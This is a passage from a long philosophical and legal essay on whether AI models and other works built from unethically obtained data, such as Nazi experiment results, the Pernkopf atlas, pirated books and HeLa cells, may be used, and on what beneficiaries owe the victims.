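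The Federal Administrative Court did not adopt that reasoning on appeal, though Heuking's *Effects of the unlawfulness of initial processing of personal data* (2026) says more cautiously that the court "did not expressly follow" the authority. CRIF still lost, because the judges considered each company's conduct separately and found that AZ Direct had broken the rules by passing the data on for a new purpose, and CRIF by using the data without a legal basis. Since both companies were at fault, the judges did not need to decide whether an innocent recipient could use such data. Heuking adds that the authority has since become more open to that possibility.

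The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed AI directly in December 2024. According to EDPB (2024), the Irish regulator had asked, among other things, what follows for the use of a model if its developer processed personal data unlawfully. The Board's Opinion 28/2024 distinguishes three situations:

1. The model still contains personal data, and the developer uses it. The effect of the earlier breach then depends on the purpose of the later use, according to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*.
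2. The model still contains personal data, and a different company uses it. That company has to check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. It should look at where the data came from, how serious any breach was, whether a court or regulator has found one, and whether technical measures keep the data from coming out.
3. The developer has made the model anonymous, so that nobody can recover personal data from it. The earlier breach then no longer makes the use of the model unlawful, as SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* explains.

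The Board's advice for a company that uses someone else's model also makes sense ethically. Under it, the company is blameless only if it has checked how the model was made, and it should check more when more is at stake. A hospital that bought a model trained on the clinic's archive could not excuse itself by pointing to the seller's assurances.

The rule on anonymous models is much weaker as an ethical rule, because data protection law is concerned with information about identifiable people. Suppose the developer of the clinic model removes every trace of the psychiatric notes and of the prisoners' identities. The model would no longer expose anyone, but it could still describe the drug interaction that the doctor discovered by testing drugs on men who could not refuse. Anonymity removes only one of the reasons against using the model. If developers could make any data acceptable by anonymising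 the model afterwards, a future doctor with captive patients could still sell them his data.

### Independent source, inevitable discovery and attenuation

American judges who exclude illegally obtained evidence have had to decide how far the taint of an illegal search extends. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers had unlawfully seized a company's papers. They copied and photographed the papers, returned them under a court order, and then used what they had learned to demand the originals. The Supreme Court did not allow this. A developer who trains on stolen files, deletes them and keeps the model is doing something similar.

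But Justice Holmes added that the facts in the papers had not become "sacred and inaccessible", and the government could still prove them if it learned them from an independent source. Judges later recognised two more limits. The rule is meant to deter police misconduct, and all three limits exist because that purpose does not require putting the police in a worse position than if they had behaved properly, or keeping out evidence that has little connection to the misconduct.

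**Independent source.** In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents entered a warehouse illegally and saw bales of marijuana. They then obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the search under the warrant was independent of the first entry, meaning the agents would have asked for the warrant even without the illegal entry.

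This principle fits the fact about quinine, because 200 clean documents state it and would almost certainly have taught it to the model on their own. It seems right that nobody should have to avoid a model's answer about quinine for the prisoners' sake. The principle is harder to apply to the highest safe dose. Agents can keep a warrant application separate from an illegal entry, but training on clean and tainted documents adjusts the same weights, and nobody can tell which documents supplied the dose. A developer can separate them only by training a model without the archive. If that model can state the dose, the developer has an independent source for it and might as well use the clean model.

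An independent source does not help with the psychiatric notes, because a model that learned them entirely from the gossip sites would expose the prisoner just as much.

In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective had improperly persuaded a murder suspect to lead police to the body of a ten-year-old girl. Some 200 volunteers were already searching the area and getting closer. The Court allowed the evidence under the **inevitable discovery** rule because prosecutors had shown that the searchers would probably have found the body anyway.

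A developer could similarly argue that it would have got its data lawfully anyway. This is plausible if, say, it had already signed a contract for a medical database that reports the drug interaction. It is not enough that the developer could have bought the data, because every company that pirates books could have bought them, and usually it pirated them to avoid paying. The search in *Nix* was already under way, so a developer should also have to point to something it was doing at the time. Unit 8200 could have paid Arabic speakers to record conversations, but that doesn't help its case unless it had plans to do so.

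The standard of proof in *Nix* would also be useful here. Prosecutors must show that police would more likely than not have found the evidence lawfully. A 43% chance that the model would have learned the safe dose without the archive does not meet that standard.

Under the attenuation doctrine, judges admit evidence if its link to the illegal act is weak enough. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), police unlawfully arrested a man, who was released and came back voluntarily several days later to make a statement. The Court allowed prosecutors to use it. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Court told judges to consider how much time had passed, what had happened in between, and how deliberate and serious the misconduct was.

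Time does little to weaken the link in a model, because a passage it could recite in 2024 is still there in 2026 if nobody has changed the weights. A long chain of technical steps doesn't weaken it much either. Wong Sun's statement was admissible because he freely chose to make it after the police had wronged him. Converting a file or running another round of training involves no such choice by the people who were wronged. The closest equivalent would be for the victims to agree to the use after being told everything. If the council at Gila River approved the Pima table for teaching, for example, students who used it would have a much better excuse than the thirty-odd years since the data reached the archive in California.

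The seriousness of the original misconduct matters more for how strongly we should react than for whether the trained model is linked to it. A small trace of data from coerced medical experiments in a model may deserve more concern than a large share of text from pages whose owners forgot to block a crawler.

### Models built from other models

Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning adjusts that model's existing weights, so the new model can inherit passages the old one memorised. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can even make such passages easier to extract. A company that downloads the clinic model and fine-tunes it to write insurance letters may therefore be distributing the psychiatric notes without having seen the archive. The Board's advice to check a model's origins applies fully to this company, though the company can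 check only what the first developer discloses.

Distillation works differently, because the new model learns from the old model's answers and need not share any of its weights. If the old model never reproduces the psychiatric notes in its answers, the new model cannot learn them from those answers. Facts carry over more easily. Suppose that 20 of the answers mention the drug interaction whenever the old model has learned it, and that each one again gives the new model a 5% chance of learning it. The new model then learns the interaction with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since the old model has an 87% chance of having learned it, the overall chance is about 56%, compared with zero without the archive.

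The developer of the distilled model may never have heard of the prison clinic. Nobody could reasonably call the developer complicit in the experiments, and its model exposes none of the prisoners. Yet whenever the model warns a patient about the two drugs, it passes on something the doctor learned by testing them on men who could not refuse.

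## Respect for the victims: consent, disclosure and credit

The men from the prison clinic, or their families, might object to strangers using what the doctor learned by experimenting on them, even in a model that reveals nothing personal about anyone. If the experiments ended long ago, deterrence cannot explain that objection. The objection makes sense only if using the knowledge later can wrong the victims again.

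Reusing unethically obtained knowledge sometimes plainly wrongs the victims again, as when someone copies a prisoner's psychiatric notes for a new audience. This is less obvious with a cooling curve or a fact about two drugs, because neither identifies anyone.

### Dignity and control

According to Kant, people have a dignity that doesn't depend on what they do or what happens to them. Farahani and Janhonen point out that, on this view, the Nazi doctors could not take away their victims' dignity. Later researchers can't either, but they can fail to respect it by treating the victims as "not yet fully tapped-out resources".

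The philosopher Quinn, whose argument Farahani and Janhonen report, thinks Kant's idea does not do justice to survivors who feel that using the data harms them. She ties dignity to control over one's own life. People have that control in different degrees, and the doctors took nearly all of it from their prisoners. She concludes that the victims, or their relatives or other representatives, should decide what happens to the data. That would restore some of the victims' lost dignity, even after their deaths, because others could carry on with what mattered to them.

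Her definition awkwardly implies that a newborn baby has almost no dignity, because it controls almost nothing. But her practical proposal doesn't depend on the definition. Much of what was wrong at Dachau was that the prisoners had no say in what the doctors did to them, and a scientist who uses the results without asking anyone repeats a small part of that.

Her proposal also helps with the popular argument that using the data gives meaning to the victims' deaths. One reader of a blog post on Nazi data wrote that if torturers were going to kill him or her anyway, it would be better if the result later saved someone. That answer is sincere, but it settles the matter only for the person who gave it. Farahani and Janhonen object that people who argue this way measure the prisoners by their usefulness, and that nobody can assign a meaning to another person's suffering at will.

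Survivors disagree about whether the data should be used. Susan Seiler Vigorito and Eva Kor rejected any use of it, while Robert Pozos knew of a few survivors who thought it permissible. Joseph Polak, a rabbi who survived the Westerbork and Bergen-Belsen camps as a child, would allow surgeons to use drawings of Nazi victims in some circumstances. Quinn's proposal works well for a photograph of one man, because his family can decide about its use, but a cooling curve pools measurements from many men. A majority vote would overrule the families who refused, while a veto for each family would let any one of them block the curve's use. The case for honoring a refusal is strongest when the scientist could manage without the data.

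### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

Most of the people the Nazi doctors experimented on are dead. The ethicist Lynn Gillam writes in a blog post that a simple utilitarian would argue that nothing can harm them now, but a more careful one would also count the distress of their relatives (Gillam, *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*).

But people can wrong someone without hurting her. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will burn her diaries, then publishes them after the funeral. She will never know, yet most people would say that he wronged her, because while she was alive she cared what would happen to them. A sceptic can answer that we keep promises to the dead for the sake of the living, who want to be able to trust one another, but on that view too he should have burned the diaries.

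The prisoners at Dachau are a harder case because nobody promised them anything and few left any record of what they wanted done with the measurements. Some might have wanted doctors to use the data. If nobody knows a dead person's wishes, it is hard to say that a particular use goes against those wishes, and the living have a stronger claim to be heard. Relatives may know what the person would have wanted, and their own feelings are also at stake.

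In Gillam's own view, society owes the victims recognition that they were wronged, a serious effort to punish the people responsible, compensation, and a duty not to forget or whitewash what happened. If society has broadly met these obligations, she thinks it may be ethical to use the data for a good purpose, provided that the user is completely open about the source and clearly condemns the methods. By her standard, the scientists who cited the Dachau figures for decades without explaining them fell short, even if their purposes were good.

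Readers of her post questioned whether society has met these obligations. One pointed out that the Allies recruited thousands of Nazi scientists after the war and that slave labourers received little or no compensation. Gillam also compares the data to organs from murder victims. A reader whose grandparent survived the Holocaust replied that a murder victim can agree to donate before death, or the family can agree afterwards, while the prisoners had no choice. This is a good reply, because consent from someone entitled to give it is what allows a surgeon to transplant a murder victim's heart. It applies equally to Dennis Plaisted, who used the organ example against the charge of complicity.

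In Gillam's test, an AI developer's behaviour comes second. A company could fail the test even if it were fully open about having trained a model on prisoners' phone calls, because the recording continues and nobody has admitted that training on the calls was wrong.

### The Pernkopf atlas

Surgeons have had to answer these questions in the operating room, because one of the most detailed anatomical atlases shows people the Nazis executed. Eduard Pernkopf, an anatomist at the University of Vienna, began publishing it in 1937, and it eventually appeared in five languages. He was also a Nazi official, and as dean of the medical faculty he helped expel hundreds of Jewish scientists and students. Some of his illustrators included swastikas or SS lightning bolts in their signatures. The publisher later airbrushed out the swastikas but left the lightning bolts.

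Most surgeons who used the atlas knew none of this until the mid-1980s, when an American physician and a medical illustrator published what they had found. The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994. In 1997 the university set up an inquiry at the request of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. Yee, Zubovic and colleagues (2019) summarise its findings in *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy*. Between 1938 and 1945 the anatomy institute received at least 1,377 bodies of people who had been guillotined or shot by a Gestapo firing squad. More than half of the executions in Vienna were political, and the 526 convictions for "high treason" covered minor offences as well as active resistance.

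The atlas has 791 illustrations, and the artists made about half of them before 1938 or after 1945. The inquiry concluded that 41 plates definitely show executed people and that the origin of about 350 others is unclear. Some post-war plates may also show victims, because the institute kept many of the bodies for several years.

The people shown in the atlas were not executed so that they could be painted, just as the patients in the Warsaw Ghetto hunger study were not starved for research. Anatomists had also long used the bodies of executed prisoners legally. But the Warsaw doctors were victims alongside their patients. Pernkopf's plates are tainted because he served the regime that was killing the people whose bodies he used, and he benefited as the number of executions rose.

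Surgeons still use the atlas because they value its pictures of nerves and second-hand copies are easy to find. Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon at Washington University in St Louis, often consults it, according to the BBC's *Eduard Pernkopf*. Yee and colleagues, who include Mackinnon, describe an operation on a 50-year-old woman who had had severe knee pain since a partial knee replacement. She rated the pain at nine out of ten and said she would consider having the leg amputated. During the operation the surgeon, who had thirty years' experience, could not find the nerve that was causing the pain. No colleague knew that part of the body better, and other atlases did not show it in enough detail. Yee e-mailed the relevant plates from Pernkopf's atlas, the surgeon finished the operation, and the patient was free of pain for the first time in many years.

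Yee and Mackinnon had asked Polak whether they could go on using the paintings, and he and the bioethicist Michael Grodin answered in the Vienna Protocol (2017), a ruling based on Jewish law. Their reasoning differs sharply from Quinn's. In Jewish law people do not own their bodies, so even a person's written permission for scientists to copy parts of her body after death would not make the copying permissible. The duty to respect a dead body therefore does not depend on what the dead person would have wanted. But almost every rule can be broken to save a life, and a painting is further removed from the dead person than the body itself. Polak and Grodin conclude that surgeons may use the atlas in limited circumstances. They think rabbis who agree would probably still be reluctant unless the paintings carried "an elaborate warning label" about where the bodies came from. If the atlas were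 certain to save a life, surgeons would probably have a duty to use it.

Knee pain isn't fatal, and Polak and Grodin themselves have warned against interpreting "saving a life" too broadly. The woman in St Louis was close to losing a leg, so the exception fits her case better than that of a student revising for an exam.

Yee, Coombs and colleagues surveyed surgeons for *Nerve Surgeons' Assessment of the Role of Eduard Pernkopf's Atlas* (2019). Of the 182 who replied, 59% had heard of the atlas and 13% were using it. After reading its history, 69% were comfortable with using it, 15% were uncomfortable and 17% were undecided. About three quarters of the uncomfortable and undecided surgeons said they would use it if some or all of four proposed conditions were met: an explanation of the atlas's history, agreement among bioethicists, approval by a rabbinical court, and an official memorial to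 the victims. *Oral and maxillofacial surgeons' assessment of the role of Pernkopf's atlas* reports a similar survey of 181 jaw and face surgeons, of whom 49% knew of the atlas and 9% used it.

Only about a quarter of the nerve surgeons replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The twenty respondents of Jewish descent were more divided than the rest. Before they read the conditions, eight were comfortable with using the atlas and nine were uncomfortable; afterwards, fifteen would use it and five would not. The surveys show that disclosure and a memorial would reassure many surgeons, but not whether the conditions would satisfy the people with the most right to object.

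The Medical University of Vienna, which owns many of the original paintings, wants doctors to stop using Pernkopf's atlas where they can. Müller and Druml (2021), in *Note to the Users of Pernkopf's Atlas*, ask surgeons and teachers to avoid it out of respect for the victims, but leave the decision to each user. Historians and anatomists at the university have argued that the atlas is replaceable. Their medical students learn anatomy without it, mainly by dissecting donated bodies. About 3,500 surgeons and other practitioners take postgraduate courses there each year, and they can rehearse operations on donated bodies. The anatomists add that nerves vary from person to person, so a surgeon who gets lost may have a patient with unusual anatomy, for whom no atlas would help. One of the plates that Yee's team chose to show that Pernkopf's atlas is superior shows a nerve in a very rare position.

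This is a strong case against using the atlas for teaching. It is weaker for surgeons without access to a thousand donated bodies a year, and it hardly applies to a surgeon already operating. The Viennese critics accept that nobody could reasonably object to using the atlas if it were a patient's only or best hope, so the two sides disagree mostly about how often that happens.

It is also unclear who can speak for the people in the paintings. In *The history of the Vienna Protocol*, Hildebrandt praises the protocol as the only guidance of its kind that represents the people the Nazis persecuted, but no more than eight of the 1,377 executed people were Jewish. Yee and colleagues argue that the protocol's conditions make sense for people of any faith. That may be true, but a rabbi cannot consent for an Austrian socialist's grandchildren, so if Quinn is right, someone should ask the families.

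Identifying victims has become a little easier. *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains* (Seidelman, Elbaum and Hildebrandt, 2017) presents an expert meeting's recommendations on newly discovered remains. It says institutions should try to identify each victim, tell the family and write a biography, and should settle for an anonymous memorial only when every attempt at identification has failed. Müller and Druml wrote that nobody could determine which plates show victims, partly because the anatomy institute had lost its records in the war. But staff clearing out the institute's library in 2019 had found most of its mortuary registers. *Die Leichenbücher des Wiener Anatomischen Instituts (1924–1959)* (Schaukal and Bauer, 2026) describes these registers, which give names, ages and dates of death, with a gap from 1940 to 1942. They rarely record what the anatomists did with a body, so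 historians can often learn whose bodies arrived but not who is in a painting. Researchers have linked some victims to specific illustrations in another atlas of the period, by Spalteholz and Spanner, as Szasz reports in *The unethical history behind anatomical atlases*.

### A patient who found himself in a textbook

Living people can speak for themselves, and continued use can hurt them directly. In 2023 a medical professional found pictures of himself as a child in publicly available teaching materials. Doctors had taken them while he was a patient at hospitals in Poland, and nobody had told him they were in circulation. Bujek (2026), in *Pediatric Clinical Images Without Consent*, traces the pictures through more than 40 editions and reprints of medical textbooks, as well as lectures, slide collections and websites. They show the whole bodies of children aged about three to seventeen,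 some with faces and intimate parts visible. Some editors had covered the eyes, which didn't reliably prevent recognition. Bujek found no record that anyone had consented to publication.

In August 2025 the Polish Patient Rights Ombudsman confirmed that continuing to distribute the pictures violated patients' rights. University libraries and websites still had them in 2026. Nobody could withdraw every copy, because publishers, universities and websites each controlled only some. The man discovered the pictures only because his work led him to medical textbooks, so other children pictured may never find out.

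This case is much easier than the Pernkopf case because the man can say what he wants, and other pictures can teach students the same things. Each new reader sees a body that the man never agreed to show. Even if a parent had signed a form in the 1990s, it would be reasonable to ask for his own consent as an adult. Bujek also wants hospitals to separate consent to treatment from consent to publication, since a family that needs a doctor may feel unable to refuse.

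Bujek warns that developers may collect such pictures for AI training when they scrape teaching websites or scan old textbooks. An image generator that had memorised one could show it to people who have never opened the book. In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, the anatomists Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026) argue that people who donate their bodies to science should give explicit written consent before anyone uses their bodies to train AI, and that the same rule should apply to hospital scans. That seems right for new donors, because someone who agreed to let students dissect her body has not obviously agreed to help build a commercial product.

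### Disclosure for datasets and models

A sheet of paper can be enough to disclose a book's history. In 1997 the University of Vienna sent libraries a one-page letter about the atlas, leaving them to decide "whether and in what way" to use it, according to *Body of evidence*, an article about teaching with the book. Müller and Druml have written a newer version, which they ask owners to print and put in every volume. In it they explain who Pernkopf was and where the bodies came from, admit what historians don't know, and ask readers to use something else. Mackinnon keeps articles about the atlas's history inside the cover of her copy. Before showing patients a plate, she tells them the history and asks their permission.

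Users don't read a model's training data before asking it a question, so a developer has to explain the data's origins elsewhere, most naturally in documentation attached to the dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions, including who collected it, whether the people in it knew, whether they consented and whether they could withdraw consent. In a datasheet for the Pima diabetes table, the archive could admit that nobody seems to have asked the community about uses outside diabetes research. That would at least inform students who download the table.

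European law requires less detail. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has obliged developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the main collections of data and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Lawmakers mainly wanted to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights. A newspaper may learn from the summary that a developer scraped its site, but the summary could easily omit the 400 documents from the prison clinic, which make up 0.004% of that imaginary corpus. It also covers where the data came from but not how anyone treated the people in it. Securus's call-monitoring model would probably fall outside the law, because it has a narrow purpose and the company sells it to American prisons.

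A developer who knows about a tainted source could do better by describing it in the model's public documentation, much as Müller and Druml did for the atlas. Hospitals could then refuse the model, and victims who had never heard of the training could object, though disclosure would not repair the wrong or replace the victims' consent.

### Credit in individual answers

Scientists also expect credit for particular ideas. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine scholars who ask a chatbot to help with a paragraph. The result closely follows an argument that someone called Smith published in 1975, but the scholars don't cite her because they have never heard of her and the chatbot doesn't mention her. Earp and colleagues argue that Smith may suffer an "attributional harm", the loss of credit she deserves, even though nobody meant to plagiarise.

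Plagiarism usually involves two wrongs, because the copier takes credit he hasn't earned and the author loses credit she deserves. If the scholars say openly that a chatbot helped them, they avoid the first wrong, but Smith still gets no credit. Earp and colleagues also point out that another scholar who read Smith years ago and forgot her could pass on her idea without crediting her. That scholar might deserve some blame, but a chatbot can't, and it may do the same to thousands of authors.

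Whether Smith has lost anything depends on whether her article influenced the paragraph. If the scholars had given the chatbot her article, or it had found the article in a web search, the connection would be clear and they could cite her. The connection is much harder to establish if her ideas came from the model's training. The model might have produced the same argument even if she had never written anything, in which case it is hard to see how she has been wronged. Technical attribution methods are too unreliable to settle most such cases.

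Missing credit can also keep readers from finding corrections. Earp and colleagues imagine that a later scholar finds a mistake in Smith's argument and someone else corrects it. Readers who don't know the idea is Smith's won't look for the correction. Something like this may already have happened with the old warnings against warming very cold patients, some of which may go back to Dachau. A doctor who reads such a warning without a reference can't check it against Robert Berger's criticisms of the data.

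Smith wants credit as an author, but the men in the prison clinic wrote nothing, and acknowledging them means admitting what the doctor did to them. Ordinary citation can credit the perpetrator instead of the victims. People call the Vienna atlas "Pernkopf", after the anatomist, while the people he dissected remain anonymous. Arthur Caplan's proposal not to name the Nazi scientists would deny them credit, but it wouldn't acknowledge their victims.

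It would be more sensible for a chatbot to put the history of the prisoners one click away than to mention them in every warning about the two drugs, because a patient who has just swallowed both needs the warning first. It would also make sense to include this history only for facts that plainly depend on the tainted source, such as the interaction between the drugs, and not for the well-known side effect of quinine.

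### When naming exposes people

Victims of different wrongs may want opposite things. The Nazis tried to erase the people they murdered, so publishing a name and a biography can undo a little of what they did. The man in the Polish textbooks wants less attention, and Bujek leaves out his name and most identifying details. Crediting him in the way the expert meeting recommended for the dead would have helped readers find the pictures.

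Honouring victims and protecting their privacy can conflict, even for people who died long ago. Some of the people in the Spalteholz–Spanner atlas came from a psychiatric institution where the Nazis killed patients. Naming them honours them, but it also reveals that they were psychiatric patients, and their relatives may disagree about whether anyone should know. The expert meeting recommended telling families, who have a chance to object if the institution tells them before it publishes a name.

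Openness about datasets carries a similar risk. Publishing ImageNet let critics find the voyeuristic photographs in it, but it also let anyone identify the women in them. A developer can be open about its data without publishing it. It can describe how the collector got the data, how many people are affected and what happened to them, and let those people decide whether to add their names.

Asking victims for permission can be intrusive too. The Pima table contains no names, so a researcher would have to work out who each woman was before asking her. The Gila River council could consider the request for the whole community without anyone identifying the women. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded have no council that could safely answer for them. The army can probably identify many of the callers, but it is the party that wronged them. An outside researcher would have to get the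 recordings from the army and listen to them before asking the callers' permission.

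## Benefiting from a wrong, and what beneficiaries owe

People who gain from tainted data may owe the victims something even if nobody can safely ask the victims for permission. Many of these people had no part in the wrong. A hospital that buys a model in good faith did not deceive the patients whose records were used to train it, but its model is better because somebody else did. Some philosophers think such a gain can create a debt to the victims, a view called the beneficiary pays principle.

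The principle matters most for people who neither committed the wrong nor helped commit it. If Securus owes prisoners compensation, it owes it for its own conduct, and the principle isn't needed to explain that.

### Butt's argument from condemnation

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Daniel Butt (2007) imagines four farmers who live apart on an island. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop to get through the year. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700, while B, C and D do just enough to harvest 200. D then secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land but bungles it. Her crop and C's fail, B's doubles to 400, and D dies. C will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos. A can spare them most easily, yet Butt thinks B should provide them, because the diversion that ruined C's crop also gave B the extra food.

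Most people accept some duty to save a life, but Butt thinks beneficiaries can owe compensation even when the victim would get by without it, because anyone who condemns an injustice must want its effects undone. Suppose an unknown enemy tampers with a couple's will, so that their estate goes to a stranger instead of their daughter. If the stranger says she is sorry but refuses to give up the estate, Butt thinks her words are empty, writing that "the refusal undermines the condemnation."

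Robert Fullinwider argued that people need not pay for benefits they never chose. In his example, a neighbour has paid a construction crew to resurface his own driveway. The neighbour's enemy swaps the instructions, and the crew resurfaces Fullinwider's driveway instead. Fullinwider thinks paying the neighbour would be generous, but he has no duty to do it.

Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because it seems to offer a choice between paying the whole cost, say £500, and paying nothing. If Fullinwider would gladly have paid £200 for the new driveway, he can hand over £200 and be no worse off than before. Butt therefore limits the debt. Paying must not leave beneficiaries worse off than if the wrong had never happened, and the wrongdoer should normally pay first. His limits amount to this:

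most a beneficiary owes = the smaller of G and L

G is the beneficiary's net gain from the wrong, and L is the part of the victim's loss that nobody has compensated. Here G is £200 and L is £500. Fullinwider therefore owes the neighbour at most £200, and only the enemy owes the other £300.

### Whether the gain itself matters

In *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013), Carl Knight argues that the usual examples equally support the view that people with undeserved good luck should help people with undeserved bad luck. If a landslide had diverted the river, B's extra food would seem just as suitable for feeding C. Robert Huseby rejects the principle altogether in *Should the Beneficiaries Pay?* (2015). A sceptic can also explain the case of the will without the principle. The couple meant their daughter to have the estate, so she has a better claim to it than the stranger, whether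 or not the stranger has gained overall.

These critics make it doubtful that benefit alone creates the duty. But in practice, Knight's view and Butt's often place the duty on the same person, and they differ mainly when the beneficiary is badly off or the victim is rich. Suppose a struggling clinic saves money with a model whose makers used false accounts to distill it from a wealthy company's model. On Butt's view, the clinic could owe the company up to the amount it gained, but on Knight's it probably owes nothing, which seems more sensible.

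Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* summarises another objection. If condemning a wrong commits beneficiaries to undoing its effects, it should commit the victims too, so victims would have a duty to accept compensation, which nobody believes. Butt could answer that a victim may waive a claim, as a lender may forgive a debt. But then the duty depends on the victim's claim as well as on the beneficiary's consistency, so a beneficiary cannot fulfil it without giving the victim a say.

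Other philosophers accept the principle but refine it. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Avia Pasternak thinks that people who choose to benefit when they could have refused owe more than people who benefit unwittingly or under duress. Christian Barry and David Wiens (2014) argue that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to victims if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm.

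### An heir and a hospital

A woman inherits a painting that her grandfather bought without knowing it had been stolen from another family. Almost everyone thinks she should return it once she finds out, including people who reject the beneficiary pays principle, because it isn't really hers. The law is less certain. Butt notes that a buyer in good faith sometimes has to return stolen goods without a refund, while in other cases the original owner bears the loss. Barry and Wiens's test also implies that she should return the painting, since the family goes without it as long as she keeps it.

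Suppose instead that her grandfather sold the painting and spent the money on her education. She still benefits, and Butt would say she may owe the family something if nobody else will compensate them. But she isn't keeping anything from them by being educated, so on Barry and Wiens's test she probably has no special duty.

Data is more like the education than the painting. Suppose a company gets the records of 50,000 patients by pretending to audit their clinics' bills, then trains a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. A hospital buys the model in good faith and saves £400,000 a year after paying the fee. The best model trained on properly obtained records would have saved £370,000. The hospital's gain from the wrong is therefore only £30,000 a year, or 60 pence for each patient whose records were taken.

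The patients' loss is harder to work out. They still have their records, and they would get nothing back if the hospital stopped using the model. They lost the chance to refuse or set terms, and a company that lied now holds information about their health. One could value this loss at the fee they would have accepted, but a patient who would have refused any offer has no such fee.

Nobody can hand anything back, so it is more useful to ask whether the hospital is keeping the harm going. It is doing so if the model can reproduce the records, because using the model may expose someone. It may also be doing so if its yearly fee pays the company to trick more clinics. In either case, the hospital should stop using the model or get the company to change it, however little the hospital has gained. Otherwise the hospital owes much less, and the company should pay first.

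Pasternak's distinction matters when the contract comes up for renewal. If the hospital learns the truth in March and renews in April, it has chosen to benefit and is no longer an unwitting beneficiary.

### The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic downloaded the pirated books itself, so it was not an innocent beneficiary. But its settlement with authors and publishers shows how a company can pay hundreds of thousands of people for copies that cannot be returned. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Under her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each, four times the usual award in copyright cases.

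The list is much shorter than the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. About three million were duplicates and 2.5 million were in languages other than English, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*. To qualify, a book also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office in time. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Only 350 valid opt-out requests came in, covering 1,802 works.

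The judge cut the lawyers' fee from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million. The novelist Courtney Milan then calculated that each claimed work would receive $3,127.28, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The first instalment, $2,203.56 per work, went out in the week of 23 November (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). The rest is due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

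Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and all copies of them, except those the law requires it to keep, but its models are still in use. The company has stated that no part of either collection was used to train any language model it has released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), however, describes the payment as following Anthropic's use of pirated copies to train Claude. Both could be true if Anthropic used these files only for models it never released, or used pirated books from elsewhere. If the company's statement is accurate, people who use Claude have gained little from these two collections and owe the books' authors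 nothing as beneficiaries.

Most of the criticism concerned who was paid and how much. Authors whose publishers had failed to register their books got nothing for them. If a book's publishing contract is still in force, the publisher usually takes half the money. Writer Beware estimated that the publisher Bloomsbury would receive about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles. One author complained that her first publisher had failed to register three of her books and would now take half the money for the two it did register.

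Other objectors thought the total was too low, because American law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, which would have come to about $72 billion. The judge answered that the authors might have lost at trial, and that a verdict of many billions would also have been risky, since courts have limited awards that large. The most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Authors whose works are not on the list can still sue, though those whose books were never registered would find it harder to win much.

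Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who brought the copyright case against Anthropic, told NPR that he was proud of the result, but he hesitated to call it an all-out win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*).

### Henrietta Lacks's cells

Long before chatbots, researchers faced a similar problem with living cells, which, like knowledge, can multiply without leaving the original owner with less. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a 30-year-old Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking her permission to use them for research. She died that year. The cells, called HeLa after her, were the first human cells to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory, and scientists used them to test the polio vaccine and in much later research. Her family did not learn that the cells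 were being used until the 1970s.

In 2021 Henrietta Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells HeLa products, for unjust enrichment. The company argued that the claim came too late. The two sides settled confidentially in August 2023, and the estate later reached a confidential settlement with the drug company Novartis.

Neither company took the cells in 1951, so the suits relied on something close to Butt's idea. But the companies were knowing beneficiaries, because the cells' origin had been public knowledge for decades. Pasternak would expect them to pay more than someone who received a vaccine. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, or whether the payments reflected profits, legal costs or the fear of bad publicity. The Bartz settlement at least lets other victims see what a work was worth and argue about it. The two companies' settlements also ended the suits before any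 judge had decided whether a company in that position has to pay.

### Money, access and apology

Individual payment recognizes each victim's claim and lets each victim refuse the money. It works for authors because publishers and registries can identify them. Notices reached possible owners of 99.5% of the works on the Bartz list. Securus could pay prisoners in much the same way, since it has a record of who made each call, and it could also stop charging them for the calls it trains on. The women in the Pima table are unnamed, so nobody can simply send them payments.

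A collective fund avoids that difficulty. The council at Gila River could decide how to spend such a fund, perhaps on treating diabetes. Robert Goodin has proposed that people give up tainted gains to society's general pool of resources, an approach that Duus-Otterström contrasts with paying the victims. Goodin's approach may be right when the victims are long dead or nobody can find them. For living victims it is a poor substitute, because the public, which may also have gained from the wrong, would get money that belongs to the victims. A fund also needs trustees whom the victims accept, so the Israeli army should not manage a fund for Palestinian callers.

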